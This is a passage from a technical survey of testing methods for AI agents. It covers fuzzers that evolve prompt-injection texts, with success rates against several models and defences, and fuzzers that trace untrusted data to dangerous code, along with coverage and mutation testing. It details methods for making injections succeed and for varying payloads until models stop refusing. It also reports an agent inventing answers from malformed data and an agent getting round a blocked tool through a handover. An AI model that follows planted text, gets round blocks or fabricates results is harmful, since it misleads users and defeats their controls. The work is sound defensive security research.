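n is the number of visits to a template, which rises by one whenever the fuzzer adds a descendant of it, and N is the total for all templates. (A small extra constant prevents division by zero.) The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose C₂ is 0.5, template A scores 0.50 after 36 visits, and template B scores 0.40 after 4. A's bonus is 0.16 and B's is 0.48, which brings their totals to 0.66 and 0.88, so the fuzzer picks B. B's bonus shrinks with each visit, and the fuzzer returns to A unless B's descendants score well. CART's Thompson sampling also balances what has worked against what is still uncertain.

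A small language model mutates a template by shortening it, expanding it, rephrasing it, merging it with another or writing a similar one. AgentVigil ran ten rounds of this on AgentDojo, against an agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini. AgentDojo's handwritten attacks succeeded in 38 per cent of cases, AgentVigil's starting templates in 63 per cent and the fuzzed templates in 71 per cent. So 25 points of the 33-point improvement came from collecting good templates beforehand, and 8 came from fuzzing. Fuzzing added 16 points in a test on web-browsing agents, where the three success rates were 36, 54 and 70 per cent. That test produced ten mutants per round instead of three, which may be part of the reason for the larger gain.

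The search also adapted to the model it ran against. When Wang and colleagues tried the best templates from the o3-mini search on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the templates succeeded in 3 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent for the handwritten attacks. Claude might still have been vulnerable to a search run against it directly. The result suggests that a tester who changes the model should run the search again instead of replaying old findings.

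### How VeriGrey uses tool calls

AgentVigil cannot distinguish an agent that ignored the planted text from one that began to follow it and then got stuck. VeriGrey can often tell them apart, because it records which tools the agent called. It takes an agent, one user task and a set of attacker's goals, and proceeds as follows:

1. It wraps every tool in a few lines of code that log the tool's name and arguments and then run the tool as usual.
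2. It writes one starting text for each attacker's goal from a fixed template, runs the agent on each text and stores the resulting sequences of tool calls.
3. It picks a seed and sets its energy: one mutant for having triggered a new tool, one for a new transition (one tool directly after another) and one for a new sequence.
4. A language model writes each mutant. It receives the attacker's goal, a guess at the user's task, the text that failed and the tool calls that followed. Its instructions are to connect the goal with the user's task, because models tend to ignore planted text that has nothing to do with the user's request.
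5. VeriGrey runs the agent on the mutant. If the attacker's goal is achieved, it saves the case as a vulnerability. Otherwise it keeps the mutant as a seed if the tool sequence is new, and discards it if not.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until every goal has succeeded once or the budget runs out.

The three parts of the energy overlap because a new tool usually brings a new transition, and a new transition always makes a new sequence. Suppose the bank agent has so far only read a bill and paid it. The table shows four further runs in order, using only the tool names.

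| Run | What is new | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Read bill, look up contact, pay | Tool, transition and sequence | 3 |
| Look up contact, read bill, pay | Transition and sequence | 2 |
| Read bill, look up contact, read bill, pay | Sequence | 1 |
| Read bill, pay | Nothing | Discarded |

The maximum of three, against AFL's tens of thousands, shows how much more an agent run costs.

The signal's usefulness depends on how much detail the fuzzer records about each call. If it records only tool names, it can't distinguish a payment to the landlord from a payment to a stranger. VeriGrey also logs the arguments, which distinguishes the two payments but also distinguishes two emails that differ only by a comma. If it compares the full entries, almost any run in which the agent writes free text will count as new. AFL groups similar jump counts, but Zhang and colleagues describe no comparable rule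 for arguments. A sensible compromise might be to compare the arguments that matter, such as the payee, and ignore the wording of messages.

A new sequence of tool calls can also arise by chance rather than from the mutation, and the fuzzer will still keep that mutant and use more runs to test its descendants.

### The AgentDojo experiment

For each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and each of three models, Zhang and colleagues ran one campaign with VeriGrey and another with a black-box fuzzer. Each campaign covered 8.7 attacker's goals on average and ran the agent at most 100 times, or about eleven times per goal. The table gives the average percentage of its goals that a campaign achieved at least once.

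| Model | Black-box | VeriGrey | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7 | 70.7 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6 | 81.7 | 14.1 |

VeriGrey differs from the black-box fuzzer in both its feedback and its mutations, so these results cannot show which of the two helped. Two other versions of VeriGrey, run only with GPT-4.1, each left out one of the two.

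| Version | All goals | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriGrey | 70.7 | 88.1 | 30.1 | 43.3 |
| Without tool feedback | 59.6 | 79.1 | 20.2 | 21.6 |
| Without task-aware mutation | 44.0 | 60.2 | 10.1 | 13.4 |
| Black-box fuzzer | 37.7 | 55.2 | 7.6 | 11.3 |

Removing the feedback lowered the rate by 11.1 points overall and by 21.7 points on hard goals. The paper reports a larger overall drop of 25.8 points from removing the task-aware mutation, although the two rates it gives differ by 26.7. Good mutation therefore mattered more than good feedback, which may also have been true in CART.

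On the hard goals, which need more steps or more sensitive actions, feedback and task-aware mutation seem to depend on each other. The version with only feedback beat the black-box fuzzer by 2.1 points on these goals, the version with only task-aware mutation by 10.3, and the full system by 32.0. A plausible explanation is that feedback helps little until the agent starts to follow the planted text, because the tool log can't show which attempts got further before then. In a separate test, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI tried and failed twice to carry out one attacker's goal, using a different shell command each time, before a later attempt succeeded.

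A weak search can also make a defence look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues added four common defences, one at a time, on about a third of the user tasks, again with GPT-4.1. The last two columns give the percentage of goals the attacker achieved.

| Defence | User tasks completed without an attack | Black-box | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 41.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 86.5% | 17.4% | 65.2% |
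| Mark tool results with delimiters | 81.0% | 36.4% | 67.6% |
| Stop if a classifier detects an injection | 50.4% | 5.2% | 21.6% |
| Choose the permitted tools before starting | 81.7% | 12.8% | 17.4% |

Repeating the user's request prevents hardly any of VeriGrey's successful attacks, but a tester with only the black-box fuzzer would conclude that it prevents more than half. Restricting the tools in advance is much more effective against VeriGrey, probably because it doesn't rely on the model recognising an attack. It also interferes little with legitimate tasks, many of which the classifier stops.

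### How far to trust the comparison

VeriGrey's 33-point gain is over a black-box fuzzer inspired by AgentVigil, rather than AgentVigil itself. Zhang and colleagues wrote this fuzzer because AgentVigil's code was not public at the time. It keeps every mutant and mutates each seed once, without AgentVigil's scores or upper confidence bound. It also starts from a single fixed template, whereas AgentVigil starts from a broad collection, which produced most of its improvement on AgentDojo. VeriGrey starts from the same template as the substitute fuzzer, so the comparison between those two is fair, but the full AgentVigil might have come closer to VeriGrey's result.

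The versions with one part removed are better evidence for the value of feedback. The full system uses information from the tool calls both to choose seeds and to inform the model that writes the mutants, while the version without feedback does neither. The 11.1 points could therefore come from either use. A version that showed the log to the model but chose seeds at random would separate the two effects.

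Counting a success whenever at least one attempt works is generous. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 20 per cent in eleven attempts and about 87 per cent in a hundred. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the two fuzzers, because both had the same limit on runs. But the 70.7 per cent rate doesn't measure how often any one planted text would work if an attacker used it once.

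The differences between models are hard to interpret because each model wrote the mutants used to test it. VeriGrey's low result with Gemini 2.5 Flash could mean that the model resists attacks well or that it writes weak ones. Using the same model to write all the mutants would have distinguished these explanations.

All three models date from 2025 and have since been superseded. The same paper includes a smaller test of newer models on the personal assistant OpenClaw, whose users can install "skills" from a public site. Each skill is a script with a written description. Zhang and colleagues took ten malicious skills from the site's archive. In their original form, only one worked against each of the newer models. With up to 20 runs per skill, VeriGrey found working variants of all ten skills against Kimi K2.5, nine against Claude Opus 4.6 and eight against GPT-5.2.

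These results show that rewritten attacks could still succeed against models from early 2026 that had resisted the originals. They do not show that tool feedback helped, because the test did not include a black-box fuzzer or a version without feedback for comparison. The Gemini CLI test did include a black-box fuzzer, which achieved six of ten goals to VeriGrey's nine, but that test used the older Gemini 2.5 models. Most of the evidence for using tool sequences as feedback therefore still comes from tests on GPT-4.1.

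### Other replacements for branch coverage

Fuzzers can also measure coverage without using tool sequences. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) describes U-Fuzz, which tests how agents use information stored from earlier sessions. It changes either the user's question or the stored memory, never both, so the tester can attribute a difference in behaviour to one of them. Although there are endless possible questions, U-Fuzz can make only a finite number of changes to its current seeds. It lists each combination of a seed, a type of change and the item to change, and measures coverage over that list. This measure is easy to interpret and does not depend on chance variation in the agent. However, it shows how much of the test plan the fuzzer has carried out, not how much of the agent's behaviour it has seen.

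*NeuronFuzz* (2026) guides fuzzing with the model's internal values, which it reads before the model responds. These values can distinguish two prompts that would both end in a refusal, even though a judge reading only the responses would score them the same. The method tests a language model without tools, and it requires access to the internal values, which rules out most commercial models.

### Following data to a dangerous operation

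Prompt injection exploits a weakness in the model. Agents also have ordinary software flaws, and fuzzers can use many more of the traditional fuzzing techniques to find these. For example, a calculator tool might pass its argument to Python's eval function, which runs any text it receives as code. The tool returns 27 for "3 * (4 + 5)", but other text could make it delete files. Security researchers call this a taint-style vulnerability, which means that untrusted data reaches a dangerous operation, called a sink, without an adequate check.

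Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, built AgentFuzz to find such flaws. It is a directed fuzzer, which tries to reach a chosen point in the code instead of exploring any new code it can find. It first scans the agent's source code for sinks and traces the calls that lead to each one. A language model then reads the names of the classes and functions along that path, infers their purpose and writes a request that should make the agent use them. For the calculator, it would write a request to work out a sum.

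AgentFuzz then runs the agent and scores the request:

F = 0.5 S + 0.5 / x − P

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the purpose of the target. The distance x is the smallest number of control-flow steps between the code that ran and the sink. P is a penalty that grows each time the fuzzer selects the same request or path, so that it tries others. Before any penalty, a request rated 8 at distance 4 scores 4.125, and one rated 6 at distance 1 scores 3.5. When the distance is one step or more, it adds at most half a point, so the model's rating largely decides which request the fuzzer develops next.

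That weighting suits agents, because much of their code chooses the next function at run time, and static analysis often cannot compute the distance. The experiments support the weighting. AgentFuzz found 26 vulnerabilities when it selected requests at random, 27 when it used distance alone, and 34 when it used the full score.

AgentFuzz mutates requests in two ways. If the agent used the wrong tool, a language model rewrites the request to describe the right one more closely. If the agent used the right tool but a condition in the code blocked the data, AgentFuzz treats the condition as a mathematical constraint and solves it. For example, if a function proceeds only when its argument contains a certain keyword, the solver produces a value with that keyword. AgentFuzz then finds the part of the request that supplied the argument and replaces it. Whitebox fuzzers have long solved conditions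 this way, but AgentFuzz adds a new step by using a language model to put the solution into an ordinary sentence.

AgentFuzz uses a program as its oracle, so no judge model has to decide whether the agent behaved badly. The fuzzer places a harmless marker in the request and monitors the sink while the agent runs. If the marker reaches the sink in a form the sink would execute, the test has found a vulnerability.

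Liu and colleagues tested AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents, with GPT-4o as the model. AgentFuzz examined 828 places where the code called a sink, spending up to five minutes on each. It reported 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents, all of them real and previously unknown, and 23 have received identifiers in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. LLMSmith, an earlier tool based on static analysis, found 10 of the 34 and raised 332 false alarms.

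The paper also reports that AgentFuzz found 97 per cent of the known vulnerabilities, but that set of 35 came almost entirely from AgentFuzz's own findings. In a more useful check, the researchers manually examined 83 randomly chosen calls that AgentFuzz had classed as safe and found that one was vulnerable. If the same share of all the nearly 800 calls in that class were vulnerable, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten vulnerabilities and found roughly three-quarters of the total. One case is too few for a firm estimate, but the true detection rate could easily be well below 97 per cent.

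AgentFuzz missed one case because it tests only single requests. In that case, the agent stored the untrusted text during one request, and the text reached the sink only during a second request in the same session.

### Flaws that need several tools

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for data that travels through several tools. In its main example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Every step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger's web page supply code that the agent executes. Testing each tool separately would not reveal this path.

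ChainFuzzer works backwards from the dangerous end:

1. It finds tools in which an input can influence the argument of a sink.
2. It looks for other tools that could supply that input, either directly through a returned value or indirectly through a file or database. A language model discards chains that make no sense as a task.
3. It writes a request that should lead the agent through the chain and compares the resulting trace with the plan. If the agent skips a step or uses the wrong file, a language model repairs that part of the request. ChainFuzzer accepts a request only after five correct runs in succession.
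4. It introduces test data where untrusted content could enter the chain, and checks at the sink whether the data arrived and, for most types of flaw, whether it had the expected effect. If the model refuses to pass the data on, ChainFuzzer varies its form and tries again.

The third step addresses poor repeatability, a problem in most testing of agents. In a sample of 200 chains, the agent completed the whole chain in 27 per cent of runs with the first version of the request and in 95 per cent with the repaired version. With the path nearly fixed, a tester can change the data and attribute a different result to that change, a control that VeriGrey lacks.

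The 20 agents in the test used GPT-5.1 and had 998 tools in total. ChainFuzzer identified 2,388 possible chains, wrote reliable requests for 2,213 and reported 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the agents. Of these vulnerabilities, 302 (82.74 per cent) needed more than one tool. ChainFuzzer found only the 63 single-tool vulnerabilities without the search for chains, 96 without the repair of requests and 132 without the variation of test data. Testing an agent took an average of 3.4 hours and about six million tokens, the word fragments that language models process and providers charge for.

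In repeated trials on 100 of the confirmed vulnerabilities, unvaried test data triggered the flaw in only 18 per cent of attempts, largely because the model refused or altered the data, while varied data triggered it in 89 per cent. A developer who tried one obvious attack could therefore conclude that the tool was safe when only the model's refusal or alteration of the data had protected it. Liu and colleagues found agents whose developers relied on this protection, instructing the model to reject risky requests where a check in the code would have been more reliable.

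ChainFuzzer's requests spell out the steps the agent should take, so its 365 findings show that the chains are exploitable when someone asks for those steps, but not that ordinary users would ask for them. In 225 of the findings, the dangerous data came from the user. That is serious for an agent on a company's server, where a user could attack the company, but much less so for an agent on the user's own computer. The other 140 involved outside content such as web pages, which is more worrying for most users.

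### Tool servers and newer models

In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied the approach on a much larger scale. With GPT-5.4 as the model, they scanned 39,884 public repositories of tools that use the Model Context Protocol. They found 106 new vulnerabilities, 67 of which have received CVE identifiers.

VIPER-MCP gives each request two scores from 0 to 10, one for whether the agent called the right tool and one for how far the test data got towards the sink. If the agent called the wrong tool, VIPER-MCP mutates how the request presents the task. If the agent called the right tool but the data didn't reach the sink, VIPER-MCP mutates only the data. Changing the presentation and the data separately prevents a fix to one from breaking the other.

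On 130 tool servers with known flaws, the full system triggered a flaw in 120, compared with 77 when it chose its next seed at random instead of by score. This is good evidence that graded feedback still helps with a model much newer than GPT-4.1, although the feedback measures progress towards a known target rather than the novelty of a tool sequence.

The overall miss rate of 7.7 per cent is probably too favourable, because VIPER-MCP had already found the flaws in 67 of the 130 servers. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to types of flaw it doesn't yet cover, so the misses are presumably all among the other 63 servers. The miss rate on flaws found by other people would then be about 16 per cent, still far lower than the 64 and 73 per cent of two existing scanners on the full set.

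Agents often hindered testing by cleaning up unusual values before passing them to a tool. One flaw took eight rounds to confirm because the agent kept rewriting the test data into something harmless. The models that write the tests can also hinder testing. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in that role, the system triggered flaws in at most two of the 130 servers because the model refused to write the requests. With GPT-5.4-mini, the system triggered flaws in between 83 and 88 servers.

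### Why these methods transfer best

Tracing data to a sink keeps more of ordinary software testing than other approaches to fuzzing agents do. The flaw is in ordinary code, so a program can often calculate the paths and distances to it. The oracle is exact, because a monitor at the sink records what arrived. The repair, such as replacing eval in the calculator with a function that only does arithmetic, also works whichever model the agent uses, whereas a defence against planted text may need new tests after every change of model.

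The language model mainly provides a new way to reach flaws in existing software. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes such models as a possible new source of untrusted input for existing software sinks. The same reasoning applies to flaws that exhaust a machine's resources. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* presents AgentDoS, a directed greybox fuzzer that found 36 new vulnerabilities of this kind in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

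Fuzzing tools through the agent shows that a request in ordinary language can reach a flaw, whereas fuzzing them directly can produce inputs that no model would send, as ToolFuzz's developers found with AFL. One could still object that these methods test the tools and not the agent, and that direct fuzzing would take fewer resources. Even if the agent never passes a dangerous value to a sink that lacks a proper check, a developer should still repair the sink, because another model might pass one.

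Fuzzing with an exact oracle still requires a specification. The oracle shows that untrusted data reached a sink, but whether that is a flaw depends on what the tool is for. Many coding agents have a tool for running any command, and Sun and colleagues exclude such tools because running commands is their expected behaviour. Wu and colleagues state no such exclusion, and their main example ends in a tool meant to execute files. Wu and colleagues also report no CVE identifiers or confirmations from developers, so some of their 365 findings may be tools that work as intended in a risky combination. Such a combination can still deserve a warning or a request for the user's approval, but that is a decision about the agent's design that can't be settled by monitoring the sink.

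The list of sinks is part of the specification, and people have to write it. LLMSmith missed 16 vulnerabilities because its list contained only three functions. A longer list would have caught more of them, but no list of dangerous functions would catch the bank agent's payment to a stranger, because the payment tool works correctly. Finding that failure requires a rule about payees or a check on the final balance, as well as a search such as VeriGrey's that can lead the agent to make the payment.

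## Measuring how much of an agent's behaviour has been tested

Fuzzers use coverage to steer a search. VeriGrey, for example, keeps a planted text if it leads the agent to a new sequence of tool calls. Testers can also use coverage to judge whether they have tested enough. This is harder because it requires a list of everything the tests could have exercised, whereas steering a search only requires distinguishing new behaviour from old.

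For ordinary software, test coverage is measured against the lines or branches of the code. Agents have no agreed equivalent. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), developers instead rely on project-specific judgements, such as sampling traces or setting an acceptable failure rate. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains that coverage is meaningful only if testers can divide up or bound the space of possible behaviour, and that this space is hard to define for agents.

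### Agents, tools and handovers

One way to get a finite list is to count the parts that developers have declared. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, do this for workflows in which several agents pass a conversation between them. They define four criteria:

- Agent coverage is the share of reachable agents that took part in at least one test.
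- Allowed-tool coverage is the share of permitted agent–tool pairs in which the agent used the tool.
- Restricted-tool coverage is the share of forbidden agent–tool pairs for which a test produced explicit evidence about the restriction, such as a blocked call or a refusal.
- Delegation coverage is the share of declared handovers between agents that took place.

Suppose a shop has a front-desk agent and a refunds agent, which can hand customers to each other. They share three tools:

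| | Look up order | Change bank details | Issue refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front desk | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Refunds | allowed | forbidden | allowed |

A tester runs three tests. In the first, a customer asks about a parcel and the front desk looks up the order. In the second, a customer wants a refund for a broken lamp, so the front desk passes the request to the refunds agent, which looks up the order and pays the refund. In the third, a customer insists that the front desk pay at once. The front desk tries the refund tool, and the harness blocks the call.

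In a fourth test, a customer asks the refunds agent to pay the refund into a new account. The agent tries to change the bank details, but the harness blocks the change. The agent then hands the customer back to the front desk, which changes the details.

| Criterion | After three tests | After four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Allowed tools | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Restricted tools | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
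| Handovers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Restricted-tool coverage is an odd measure because an agent that never attempts a forbidden call may leave no evidence that the restriction works. In their experiment, Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted only attempted calls for this criterion, so a low score was a good result.

The experiment covered ten public workflows with 49 agents and 47 tools. GPT-4.1-mini both wrote the requests and ran the agents, with up to five attempts per item. The requests exercised 45 of 65 allowed agent–tool pairs and 31 of 41 handovers, and they provoked forbidden calls on 23 of 248 restricted pairs. (The abstract gives larger totals for the first two, but these figures match the detailed tables.)

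Most misses involved agents more than one handover away or specialists with overlapping roles. One assistant was supposed to pass Spanish speakers to a Spanish-speaking agent but usually answered them itself. It handed over only on the fourth attempt, when the request mentioned being connected to someone else. A gap in coverage can therefore indicate a problem in the workflow as well as in the tests.

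Counting links reveals little about how an agent uses them. *AgentAssay* acknowledges that one trivial call to a tool gives the same tool coverage as many varied calls. It therefore adds measures for extreme argument values, the states an agent reaches, the models tested, and the sequences of actions and tools. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) also uses sequences, judging a benchmark by how much the correct tool sequences for its tasks differ from one another.

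Nobody can list every possible sequence, so *AgentAssay* can estimate the total as d + f₁²/(2f₂), where d is the number of distinct sequences seen, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. With 40 sequences, 12 seen once and 6 seen twice, the estimate is 52 and coverage is 40/52, or 77 per cent. If the next run produces another new sequence, the estimate rises to about 55 and coverage falls to 74 per cent, even though the tester has seen more of the agent's behaviour.

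### Branches that depend on the model's output

The program around the model has branches, some of which decide what happens to the model's replies. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how well developers test those branches. The analysis starts at each line that calls a model. It marks every line that uses the reply, or that runs only because of what the reply contained, and repeats this from the marked lines until it finds no more. If a reply contains a tool call, for example, the analysis marks the code that reads the tool's name, finds the tool and unpacks the arguments. It leaves out code that only loads settings.

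In ten popular open-source agents, the marked code made up on average 22 per cent of the lines but 32 per cent of the branches. The projects' own tests ran 44 per cent of the marked lines and 41 per cent of the marked branches. Tests ran only 5 per cent of the marked lines in RD-Agent, but 93 per cent in Kimi Code, whose developers had built reusable tools for imitating model replies.

Xiong and colleagues then classified 700 randomly chosen branch conditions by hand. A condition counts as fully covered if tests exercised every outcome.

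| Kind of condition | In the sample | Fully covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling tool actions | 165 | 63 | 38% |
| Handling tool results and other feedback | 87 | 16 | 18% |
| Recovering from errors | 51 | 9 | 18% |
| Coordinating the agent's work | 98 | 14 | 14% |
| Policy guards | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Whole sample | 700 | 179 | 26% |

Policy guards, which permit or refuse an action, come from a separate classification and can overlap with the other rows. The tests never reached about half of the 700 conditions.

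Tool calls are probably easier to test than error recovery because they follow a declared format, so a developer can write a valid call and vary it. Error recovery depends on what happened earlier in the run. Fault injection exercises the error-recovery code, so the low figure for error recovery is a good reason to use it.

All ten projects rely heavily on mock model replies. These make tests cheap and repeatable, but they don't show how a real model would reply. For example, a test can confirm that a guard blocks an oversized refund, but not whether the model would attempt one.

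### Auditing a safety benchmark

Safety benchmarks test the model's decisions, but passing one is reassuring only if the benchmark covers most of the ways an agent can do harm. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeAudit, a system that looks for unsafe behaviour a benchmark has missed.

SafeAudit's enumerator generates new scenarios in two phases. A language model first reads the list of available tools and writes out chains of calls that a user might trigger, along with ways each chain could go wrong. For example, a search might return two matching contacts, an account number might be out of date by the time the agent uses it, or the agent might not check that an action worked. The model then turns each pattern into test cases with different users, settings and degrees of delegation, such as one in which a finance chief is running payroll and has told the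 agent not to ask questions.

SafeAudit converts the benchmark into rules to decide whether a newly generated case goes beyond it. A language model writes a "must" or "must not" rule for each benchmark case, and Chen and colleagues reduce these rules to a small set that makes the agent safe on every benchmark case. SafeAudit adds the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and drops each generated case as soon as a judge model rates the agent's behaviour on it safe. The uncovered rate is the share of generated cases still rated unsafe after the last rule is added.

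The table gives the uncovered rate, in per cent, for four environments from Agent-SafetyBench.

| Model | Email | Health | Travel | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.4 | 69.6 | 51.8 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.2 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.0 | 39.8 | 46.4 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.4 | 36.8 | 21.2 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.2 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 20.4 |
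| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 11.6 | 17.6 | 26.8 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5 | 9.8 | 13.4 | 8.0 | 7.6 |

The first three models were also tested on two other benchmarks. Their rates ranged from 6.4 to 19.6 per cent on AgentHarm and from 5.6 to 78.0 per cent on ToolSafety.

These rates depend on the model as well as the benchmark, since the rate for health is about 70 per cent with one model and 13 per cent with another. A model's rate may be low because it can apply a rule to cases the rule's author never considered, or because it is cautious enough to need no rule. Llama's rates may instead be low because it often failed to complete the harmful chain of calls. The judge was 91.5 per cent accurate in earlier validation, so its errors could account for much of GPT-5's rate. Replacing the judge with GPT-4.1 lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate for email from 56.4 to 45.8 per cent.

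Chen and colleagues also varied the budget from 10 to 100 cases in two environments. The uncovered rate rose and then levelled off, which they interpret as progress towards broader coverage. But if the rate settles at 60 per cent, about six in ten of the latest cases still get past the rules, so a level curve doesn't mean the enumerator is running out of failures. Counting distinct kinds of failure would be more informative.

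### Planting defects

Mutation analysis measures the share of small changes to a program that its tests detect. An engineer makes many slightly altered copies of the program, called mutants, and runs the tests on each. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. When Xiong and colleagues applied this to the code that depends on model output, the projects' tests killed 33.6 per cent of the mutants on average.

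For a whole agent, the mutant can be an altered configuration, such as one with a missing tool, a reversed policy or a truncated conversation history. The usual definition of a kill doesn't work here because conversations vary by chance. Suppose an agent passes each of 50 scenarios 75 per cent of the time. If a tester runs the suite twice without changing anything, about nine scenarios will pass the first time and fail the second, so an identical copy of the agent would almost certainly count as a killed mutant.

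*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) counts a regression as detected when the pass rate over the whole suite falls by more than ten percentage points and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop excludes zero. Yadav computes the interval by resampling the scenarios 2,000 times and recalculating the drop each time. *AgentAssay* proposes a broader definition that also counts a significant shift in behaviour, such as the use of different tools, when the pass rate stays the same.

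Yadav planted seven defects in a τ²-bench airline agent that used GPT-5.6 Luna. The 50 hand-written tasks detected none of them. A language model generated 90 scenarios from the airline's policy, and these detected one defect, an instruction to transfer every customer to a human.

Arithmetic explains much of this. If b of the N scenarios pass before the change and involve the altered part, the defect can lower the pass rate by at most b/N through those scenarios. Only three of the 50 hand-written tasks both passed originally and needed the cancellation tool, so removing it could lower the pass rate through those tasks by at most six percentage points, which is below the threshold. All three tasks did fail, but chance changes in the other tasks added a net five passes, so the total rose from 25 to 27.

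Scoring only the seven tasks that involve cancellation reveals the damage, as passes fall from three to none. But this result is unreliable, because two of the three original passes did not recur when Yadav reran the tasks. The main study ran each scenario once per configuration. Repeating the 1,120 airline conversations would improve the study cheaply, since they cost only $3.17.

A planted change is also not always harmful. When Yadav deleted a rule about cancellations within 24 hours, the agent did better on the 13 hand-written tasks that involved the rule, because it had been applying the rule too strictly.

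### Whether coverage tracks faults

The main objection to structural coverage is that tests can exercise every link and still miss an important decision. Suppose the shop in the earlier example allows refunds only within 30 days. The four tests fully cover all four criteria, but none involves an order more than 30 days old. An agent that refunds everything would use the same tools and handovers as one that follows the policy.

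Kahani and Bagherzadeh accept that full coverage doesn't establish correctness or safety. In one of their tests, a tool returned malformed data and the agent sometimes made up a plausible answer from it. Those runs still passed, because the check only required the agent to call the tool, finish with a substantive reply and not expose the raw error message.

Testers could count written requirements instead of links. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) uses language models to measure which requirements in a prompt have matching tests, which could expose the missing 30-day case. But a person or program must first extract the requirements. Yadav's generator listed 30 requirements from the airline's policy, and none of its 90 scenarios tested the 24-hour cancellation rule.

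*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a finding from research on ordinary software that a test suite's coverage is not strongly correlated with its effectiveness once the suite's size is taken into account, whereas detecting mutants does correlate with detecting real faults. For agents, *AgentAssay* states that higher coverage goes with finding more faults and says it will test this empirically, but its experiments don't include such a test.

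The most direct attempt is *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, in which Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 mutants of their ten workflows. They ran each test three times and took the majority result. The best of three simpler suites detected 71.7 per cent of the detectable changes to the workflow's behaviour, and 55.9 per cent of the mutants that could make a forbidden tool call succeed. The simpler suites were worst at detecting deleted restrictions, catching 19 to 28 per cent of them, because few of their tests give an agent a reason to break one.

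The full-coverage suite scored 100 per cent only because detectable mutants were defined as those it could detect. It showed no change in the observed tools, refusals or handovers for 101 of the 1,084 mutants. The suite is also several times larger than the simpler suites, and many of the mutants alter the links that the coverage criteria count. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that coverage itself helps.

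Yadav's results show coverage and detection coming apart. In the table, a negative drop means that the pass rate rose.

| Planted defect | Suite | Scenarios traced to it | Largest drop through them | Observed drop | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation tool removed | Airline, hand-written | 7 of 50 | 6 points | −4 points | no |
| Policy cut to its first 40% | Airline, generated | 51 of 90 | 49 points | 2 points | no |
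| Every customer transferred | Airline, generated | 9 of 90 | 10 points | 14 points | yes |
| Every customer transferred | Retail, hand-written | 0 of 48 | 0 points | 17 points | yes |

The suite with the most coverage of a defect missed it, while another suite detected a defect that none of its scenarios appeared to cover. The transfer instruction affected conversations on many subjects, so counting only the scenarios about transfers understated its reach. The measured drop also depended on the oracle. On the generated airline scenarios, a judge reading the conversations recorded a 22-point drop for this defect, while checks on the final state recorded a 7-point drop. An agent that gives up and transfers the customer passes a final-state check if the right outcome is to change nothing.

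In the code around the model, a test can run faulty code without detecting the fault. By Xiong and colleagues' figures, the tests ran about 60 per cent of the mutants but missed more than two in five of those. The same team built HarnessTester, which generates tests using information about the data and conditions each part of the program expects. It found 43 of 250 past bugs. Without that information, it found 15 and gained about half as much coverage. Both versions were told where each bug was, so the difference in bugs found is probably due more to realistic test conditions than to coverage. HarnessTester also found 88 previously unknown bugs in current releases, including one in Browser Use that left a secret credential in a saved history.

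Some evidence does suggest that coverage helps find faults. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) reports that, on nearly all datasets and measures, faults appeared earlier when queries that retrieved new material were run first than when queries were run in random order. Every ordering used the same queries, so the size of the test suite can't explain the result. However, the systems tested look up documents to answer questions and don't take actions.

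In one comparison, Yadav tested agents with two kinds of scenario sets of equal size. Thirty routine scenarios detected none of the seven airline defects. Mixed sets of 30, which also included edge cases and awkward but legitimate requests, detected the transfer-instruction defect in 5 of 20 random draws and one other defect in one draw.

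## Simulated tools, users and worlds, and how far they can be trusted

Most of the failures described so far happened in simulated shops, airlines and inboxes. They matter only if the same agent would also fail in real ones, and a test that finds no failures is reassuring only when the simulation is about as demanding as the real environment.

Engineers can check a physical simulator by measurement. For example, they can drive a car, compare its speed at each pedal input with the speed a transmission model predicts, and correct the model's equations. An agent's environment consists of people and other people's software, and engineers have no such equations for either.

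### Three ways to imitate a tool

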